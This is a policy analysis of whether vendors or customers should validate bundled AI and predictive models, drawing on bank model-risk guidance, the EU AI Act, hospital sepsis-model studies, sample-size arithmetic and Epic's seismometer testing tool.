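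A bank can learn a lot about a model from its inputs and outputs, without reading its code. Suppose the bank buys a credit-scoring model and runs it on 10,000 loans that it made three years ago. If the model predicts 300 defaults and the bank's records show 450, the model underestimated defaults by a third.

The bank can then change one input at a time, which bankers call sensitivity analysis. If an applicant's score improves when the bank lowers the stated income, something is probably wrong. The bank can also score the same loans with a simple model of its own. If the simple model predicts defaults better, the vendor should explain why.

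The 2011 guidance also told banks to ask what data the vendor had used and whether it resembled their own customers. A model built on data from salaried workers in cities might do badly at a bank that lends to farmers. After launch, banks were to keep comparing the model's predictions with their own outcomes, and to have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

Hospitals could use most of these methods, and the Michigan researchers used the first one on Epic's sepsis model. But banks have an easier outcome to measure, since their records usually show whether a borrower paid, while hospitals have to choose among several definitions of sepsis.

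### Has the bank guidance worked?

Banks have had 15 years to follow the guidance, but no study seems to have compared how often vendor models failed at banks that validated them and at banks that did not. The available evidence covers models that banks built themselves, and it shows that validation can be poor even when it is required.

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that halved its estimate of the risk in one trading portfolio. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion. The bank's investigation found that its reviewers had approved a model that ran on spreadsheets, which staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank's review process met the guidance on paper but missed basic errors.

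Banks can also benefit from a flattering result. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that used their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. A lower risk estimate let a bank hold less capital. The banks systematically underestimated risk, and those with more to gain did so more. Banks have this incentive less often with vendor models, because a bank that overrates a credit model it bought will usually lose money on its loans.

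### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, US supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their earlier guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats validating vendor models as important, and still expects large banks to monitor them when the code is secret. Either the bank or an outside party can validate the models, so several banks might be able to share some of the cost.

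The new guidance is weaker in several ways. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and most of the country's 4,000-plus banks are far smaller. It also allows a bank to use a model before validating it when the need is urgent, if the bank takes extra care, such as by limiting the model's use.

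The supervisors' guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that uses an office assistant to summarise loan files therefore gets no detailed advice on testing the assistant, although the Federal Reserve says the bank's general risk management should cover such tools. KPMG reports that the supervisors plan to ask for public input on AI models, including generative ones. Banking is still the best precedent for expecting customers to test a vendor's model, but that expectation is now weaker and doesn't extend to much of the AI that office platforms supply.

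### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act separates "providers", who develop AI systems, from "deployers", who use them. For bundled AI, the vendor is usually the provider and the customer is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, as well as AI in many medical devices. An assistant that summarises emails would not normally count as high-risk.

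The provider must do most of the testing. It has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, test the system and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. It must also complete a formal assessment before selling the system and collect data on how the system performs after sale.

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before first use.

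None of these duties explicitly requires a deployer to measure accuracy on its own cases, though the deployer would have to do so if the vendor's instructions called for it. A hospital that followed vague instructions and watched for obvious malfunctions could argue that it had complied, even if the model missed most of its septic patients. Vendors might keep their instructions vague to avoid burdening customers.

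A customer that substantially changes a high-risk system can legally become its provider and take on the heavier duties. Local fine-tuning that the vendor planned and covered in its assessment should not have this effect. But a hospital that retrained a model in a way the vendor had not foreseen might have to take over the vendor's legal role.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk uses. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start in August 2028. The delay covers both providers and deployers, so European hospitals have to rely mainly on the existing rules for medical devices until then.

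### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must act | What counts as compliance | Testing on the customer's own data | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 | EHR vendor | Supplying model cards and managing risks | Not required | Ends on 28 December |
| Section 1557 | Hospital | Reasonable efforts to find tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk of discrimination | Not required, but useful evidence | In force, enforcement uncertain |
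| FDA device rules | Vendor | Satisfying the FDA that a device is safe and effective | Not required | In force, but many decision tools are exempt |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospital | Voluntary | Monitoring advised | Published in 2025 |
| Memo M-25-21 | Federal agency | Testing and monitoring high-impact AI | Testing required, with waivers | Deadline passed in April 2026 |
| US bank guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion | No enforceable standard | Advised | Revised in April 2026 |
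| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly the vendor, with some customer duties | Vendor tests and documents; customer follows instructions and monitors | Not explicitly required | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### Should the duty fall on vendors or customers?

Supporters of duties on vendors argue that only the vendor knows how it built the model, and that it can describe its training data once for hundreds of customers. California's attorney general adds that hospitals need this information to meet their own legal duties. AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, warned in its *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) that removing the transparency requirements could create unintended risks. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices, was also concerned about losing consistent information on how vendors develop and validate their tools, according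 to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but it did not mention model cards in its statement.

The argument for requiring customers to test AI is that a model's accuracy depends on where and how they use it. The Federal Reserve says that similar models can pose different risks at two banks, and holds each bank responsible for managing its own. Epic took a similar position after the Michigan study of its sepsis model. This served Epic's interests by shifting the blame for poor results to its customers, but later studies supported the point by finding wide differences between hospitals.

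Customers can also catch problems that vendors have little reason to publicise. Medicare is piloting AI from six vendors to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. According to records that Nonalgorithmic describes, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of them within three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Medicare bought this AI specifically for these decisions, and it has far more power over its vendors than a small hospital has over Epic.

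The main weakness of placing the duty on customers is that many can't carry it out. In June 2026, HHS officials said the health sector had asked for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Bank supervisors mostly deal with this problem by leaving smaller banks out of their guidance. If health regulators did the same, they would exempt many of the independent hospitals that report the least testing.

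## Would compulsory local validation work?

Large health systems could probably comply with a duty to validate AI locally, and some already validate it voluntarily. Many small hospitals have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely and nobody to do the work, so they would need outside help or lighter duties. No regulator seems to have imposed such a general duty on private hospitals, so the evidence comes from voluntary programmes, simulations and simple arithmetic.

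### What the proposals ask of a hospital

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should stop relying on a single external validation and adopt "recurring local validation". A hospital would first validate the model on its own past records, then run a silent trial and use the results to fine-tune the model. After launch, it would repeat the accuracy checks at regular intervals and update the model if performance slipped. Software companies already maintain their own models this way.

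Many hospital models use inputs that reflect how the hospital works, such as when doctors order tests. Youssef and colleagues write that if a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. They also reject the idea that a hospital can skip local validation because its patients resemble those in a published study. There is no validated way to measure that resemblance, and two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

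Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local validation study before use and monitoring afterwards, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They cite a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. They argue that even good results at dozens of sites would not guarantee a good result at the next one.

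Youssef and colleagues think external validation may not be necessary, while Van Calster and colleagues want more of it, at more sites. The second view seems more practical for customers of bundled AI, because results from other hospitals show how much a model's accuracy varies, and so how much a local test is likely to reveal.

Neither paper says how accurate a model must be. A mandate would have to set a standard or let each hospital choose one. Van Calster and colleagues say that common pass marks, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, have no scientific basis.

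### Scaling the review to the risk

Advocate Health, a large health system in the south-eastern and midwestern United States, uses a review process called FAIR-AI, which Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence*.

The leader who wants a tool fills in a form on its purpose, expected benefits, worst-case harms and evidence. A data scientist then goes through ten screening questions, including whether the tool supports diagnosis or treatment and whether monitoring it would take advanced expertise. A tool that raises no concerns counts as low-risk. The others get an in-depth review, including of their accuracy in patient subgroups and whether a human checks the output. If the reviewers rate a tool high-risk, a committee decides whether to allow it, limit it to a pilot or study, or reject it.

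After launch, the leader must regularly confirm that the tool is still used for the same purpose, still delivers its benefits and has shown no new risks. If the review found specific risks, the hospital must also check those, which can mean measuring the tool's accuracy again.

Wells and colleagues report that about half of the tools reviewed so far were low-risk, so the process roughly halves the number of full reviews. They also found that many tools lacked the evidence needed to support their use. They don't report how many faults the process caught, or whether patients did better.

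FAIR-AI does not require local validation of every model. Reviewers can decide that the evidence from elsewhere is strong enough, or that local data are similar enough, as may be the case in radiology. A reviewer of Epic's second sepsis model, for example, might wrongly accept the favourable results from four health systems as sufficient, although each system needed a different alert threshold to catch the same share of cases. The process also starts when somebody asks for a tool, so it could miss an AI feature that arrives in a software update.

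### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital has 60 sepsis cases a year and its model flags 36 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. With so few cases, chance could easily have raised or lowered that figure. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60), or about 6.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 48% to 72%.

| Sepsis cases in the test | Years to collect them at 60 a year | 95% interval around a sensitivity of 60% |
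|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 48% to 72% |
| 240 | 4 | 54% to 66% |
| 1,000 | about 17 | 57% to 63% |

Results from large hospitals fit this calculation. In the four-system study of Epic's second model, Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases, and Wong and colleagues reported an interval of 57% to 62%.

A small test can still expose a very poor model. If the model flagged only 20 of the 60 cases, the interval would run from 21% to 45%, and the hospital could be fairly sure that the model was not catching 60%. The hospital can also measure false alarms more precisely than missed cases, because it has more alerts than sepsis patients. If 36 of 240 alerts were correct, the PPV would be 15%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 20%.

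Monitoring is much harder with so few patients. The measured sensitivity would have to fall from 60% one year to about 42% the next before the hospital could rule out chance. Checks on subgroups are harder still. If 15 of the 60 patients belonged to one ethnic group, the confidence interval for sensitivity in that group would be 35% to 85%.

A hospital can test a model without waiting years for new cases if it can run the model on old records or retrieve past scores, but the software may not allow this. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Stanford team testing Epic's End-of-Life Index could not extract the model's past daily predictions and had to use scores from a single day for each setting. Requiring hospitals to test would therefore work better if vendors also had to store past scores and release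 them.

### What a test costs

The Stanford team compared Epic's model with one of Stanford's own, using patients in primary care and on cancer and general wards. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years. It offered many of the doctors chocolates to encourage them to answer. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months.

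TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* puts the average data scientist's salary at $106,130 a year. At that rate, 115 hours would cost about $6,000. Doctors' time costs more. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed only 19 to 176 labelled patients per setting, because they accepted a fairly wide margin of error on calibration.

The team found that on general wards, Epic's model at its higher threshold flagged 20% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised doctors, while Stanford's own model flagged 69%. On cancer wards, the figures were 27% and 89%. Stanford's model also flagged over three times as many patients, so its lower threshold probably explains part of the difference. The team judged both models against doctors' predictions, which in earlier studies ranged from poor to good at identifying who would die. All ten clinicians surveyed afterwards said that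 results like these would affect whether they used a model.

If other audits also took about 58 hours per model, a hospital with nine uses of AI would need roughly 520 hours, or a quarter of one analyst's year. This is a rough guide at best, because the two Stanford models shared some labels, which saved time, and generative tools would probably take longer to test. A large hospital system could do this much work every year, but a hospital with no analyst could not.

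Higher cost estimates include much more than testing. *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”* (Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, 2024) cites the team's 2017 estimate of nearly $220,000 to put one model into use at one institution. With bundled AI, the vendor has already done some of that work, such as connecting the model to patient records.

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Scientific American. Taken literally, this conflicts with the published tests from Michigan and MetroHealth. It may be closer to the truth if he meant that no health system could check every model continuously, since no published study shows a hospital doing so.

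### Useful models can look worse after launch

Once staff act on a model's alerts, they change the outcomes the hospital uses to judge the model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate if staff saw no alerts. The model raises 240 alerts, 60 of them for those 100 patients, so its sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value (PPV) is 25%. Staff respond and prevent 30 of those 60 deteriorations. The hospital then records 70 deteriorations, only 30 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity falls to 43% and PPV to 12.5%, although the model has not changed.

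*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated alerts that raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. This made measured sensitivity about 40% lower than its true value, and measured positive predictive value about 65% lower.

Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. In the example, suppose staff treated 100 patients before the model arrived and 220 afterwards, and treatment prevents deterioration in a quarter of those who receive it. The 120 extra treatments prevented 30 cases. Adding these to the 70 recorded cases gives the original 100. The model missed 40 of them, so its true sensitivity is still 60%.

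The correction worked well in simulations, but to use it, a hospital needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. Sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, and a hospital can't be sure that its analysis has fully allowed for this. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, while Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

A hospital could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on those patients, much as MetroHealth did in its trial. This gives a more reliable measurement, but withholding alerts becomes hard to justify once staff rely on them.

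Harmful models can also look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive, so doctors treat the patient less aggressively, and the patient dies. The record shows a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) concludes that AUROC and calibration are inadequate for judging such models after launch, and that a fall in AUROC can be a sign that patients are benefiting.

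A rule requiring every model in use to keep its AUROC above a fixed level could therefore make hospitals drop models that were helping. Requiring a silent run before launch would be safer, because the alerts can't yet affect the results. After launch, the hospital could track how many unflagged patients deteriorate. In the example, 40 of 760 do, whether or not anyone responds to the alerts. Ansari and colleagues show that this measure stays reliable as long as the model influences care only through its alerts.

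Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking how well a model built to predict 30-day survival predicts five-day survival, as an early warning of problems.

Individual centres have already tried silent runs. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports that twelve models predicting laboratory results at Stanford generally had AUROCs several percentage points lower on live patients than on past data. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (2023) describes a cancer programme that ran its models silently for 77 days. The programme decided in advance to keep a model in use only if its AUROC fell no more than 0.10 below its original value, both overall and for every patient group. Such a rule detects decline but would not remove a model that was poor from the start.

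### Would a mandate push small hospitals out of AI?

Independent hospitals already report far less testing than hospitals in a health system. If the law required a test that a hospital had no staff to run, the easiest way to comply would be to switch the model off.

If a mandate led hospitals to give up AI, patients could lose benefits such as the faster antibiotics in MetroHealth's trial. But MetroHealth had first measured its alerts for nine months, and an untested model might not help patients at all. No such mandate has been tried, so nobody knows how many hospitals would give up AI or whether their patients would be worse off.

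Hospitals could pool their cases. Seventeen hospitals with 60 sepsis cases each would have about 1,000, enough to estimate the average sensitivity to within three percentage points. However, the average may not describe any single hospital. If the model caught 45% of cases at half of the hospitals and 75% at the rest, the pooled result would be a precise-looking 60%. Pooling is best for finding faults that all the hospitals share. Each hospital would still need a basic local check that the inputs are connected correctly and the threshold is reasonable.

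Regional partners could do the skilled work. Wells and colleagues expect small systems to need such partnerships for high-risk tools, but they don't say who would pay for them or who would take responsibility for a wrong decision.

A mandate could also have tiers. Hussein and colleagues propose five levels of AI governance, from improvised to leading, so that each hospital can set targets that match its resources. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) argues that the amount of validation should instead depend on how a hospital will use the model and what could happen to patients. These approaches conflict when a small hospital uses a high-risk model. A sepsis model is no safer at a 25-bed hospital, so an exemption based on size would leave patients there with the least protection. Still requiring validation but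 letting someone else carry it out seems better, provided the hospital can afford it.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, would reduce the work over time by having hospitals retest AI devices at lengthening intervals, to find unstable devices early and check stable ones less often. Small hospitals would have trouble with the early checks, because a hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year would have only about 15 to test the device on after three months.

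Sendak and colleagues suggest enforcing local validation through federal certification of health software or through hospital accreditation, but the government is about to drop the AI requirements from certification. Accreditation looks more promising because it applies to hospitals, but the Joint Commission's current guidance is voluntary.

### Who else could do the testing?

| Design | Where the test data come from | Status in December 2026 | Published results |
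|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or regional testing | Several small hospitals | Mostly a proposal | No figures on faults found |
| National assurance laboratories | A few large health systems | Proposal | None found |
| American College of Radiology registry | Participating sites | Operating | No figures on faults found |
| Independent verification organisations | Depends on the evaluation | State laws passed, programmes just starting | None yet |
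| Epic's seismometer | The hospital itself | Available since 2024 | One reported use on a sepsis model |

A national assurance laboratory would test a model for everyone, using large and varied sets of patient records. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, who co-wrote *All models are local*, helped propose a network of such laboratories in 2023. A laboratory could afford specialists and would have enough cases to check small subgroups. It might well have noticed that the health score studied by Obermeyer and colleagues used cost as a measure of illness.

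But a laboratory's test is an external validation, with the limits that Youssef and colleagues describe. It could not reveal that one hospital had connected an input to the wrong field or saved its images in a different format from the training data.

The American College of Radiology's registry collects results from the sites that use the AI, so it can show differences between them. Radiology suits this approach because a radiologist usually writes a report on the same scan, and the registry can compare that report with the AI's output. Hospitals would have to agree on a definition of sepsis and on which scores to count before a similar registry could work for sepsis models.

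Independent verification organisations are outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a rush of state laws. None of these laws requires a hospital to have its sepsis model checked. California created an official designation for verification organisations in September 2026, but it does not require anyone who builds or uses AI to hire one. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but only of large frontier AI developers and only for catastrophic risks.

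Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover ordinary uses of AI as well. They argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use that the evaluators examined. This would stop a vendor from presenting one hospital's good result as approval for all, but hundreds of hospitals might then need separate evaluations. They would limit this burden by reserving verification for high-risk uses. Several of the authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from wider verification.

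### What is lost when the vendor supplies the test?

Epic released seismometer, a free testing tool, in May 2024. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) reports Epic's claim that the tool automates the most time-consuming part of validation, collecting and matching the data. The tool gives every model's data the same structure and can split results by patient group. Epic says it works with any model connected to the electronic health record, including other companies' models. At launch it did not cover generative AI.

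The main risk is that the vendor chooses what counts as success. At Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model looked accurate when researchers counted every score up to discharge, but no better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act. A vendor could make the first method the default in its testing tool. Each hospital's result would then be misleading, even though it was calculated correctly from the hospital's own patients.

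Seismometer has some protection against this because its code is public, so outsiders can check whether its method makes a model look better than it is. Hospitals also choose the patient groups and outcomes in a configuration file, according to Epic's *Getting Started*, so a hospital can use its own definition of sepsis if someone there knows that the definition matters. Hospitals without such a person will probably keep Epic's examples, and if hundreds do, they will all miss the same faults.

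The vendor also controls more than the code. The hospital depends on its EHR for the scores and many of the outcomes, and publishing the code wouldn't recover scores that the system never stored. The *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposal would go further by letting manufacturers keep their acceptance criteria confidential, so a hospital might learn that a device had passed without knowing the standard.

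An outside body could reduce the conflict of interest by writing the default definitions and cut-off times, while the vendor supplied the software that extracts the data. Hospitals would keep most of the savings, and their results would be easier to compare. A simple independent check, such as counting by hand how many of last month's sepsis patients triggered an alert, would help catch errors in the tool itself.

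There is little evidence yet on how well seismometer works. Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin planned to study it. *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (Gamble, 2025) reports that Michigan Medicine used it to validate its sepsis model. Michigan has some of the country's most experienced testers of Epic's models, so its success is weak evidence of how a small hospital would manage. The tool consists of programming notebooks that Epic says are for data scientists, and many of the hospitals that test least don't employ any.
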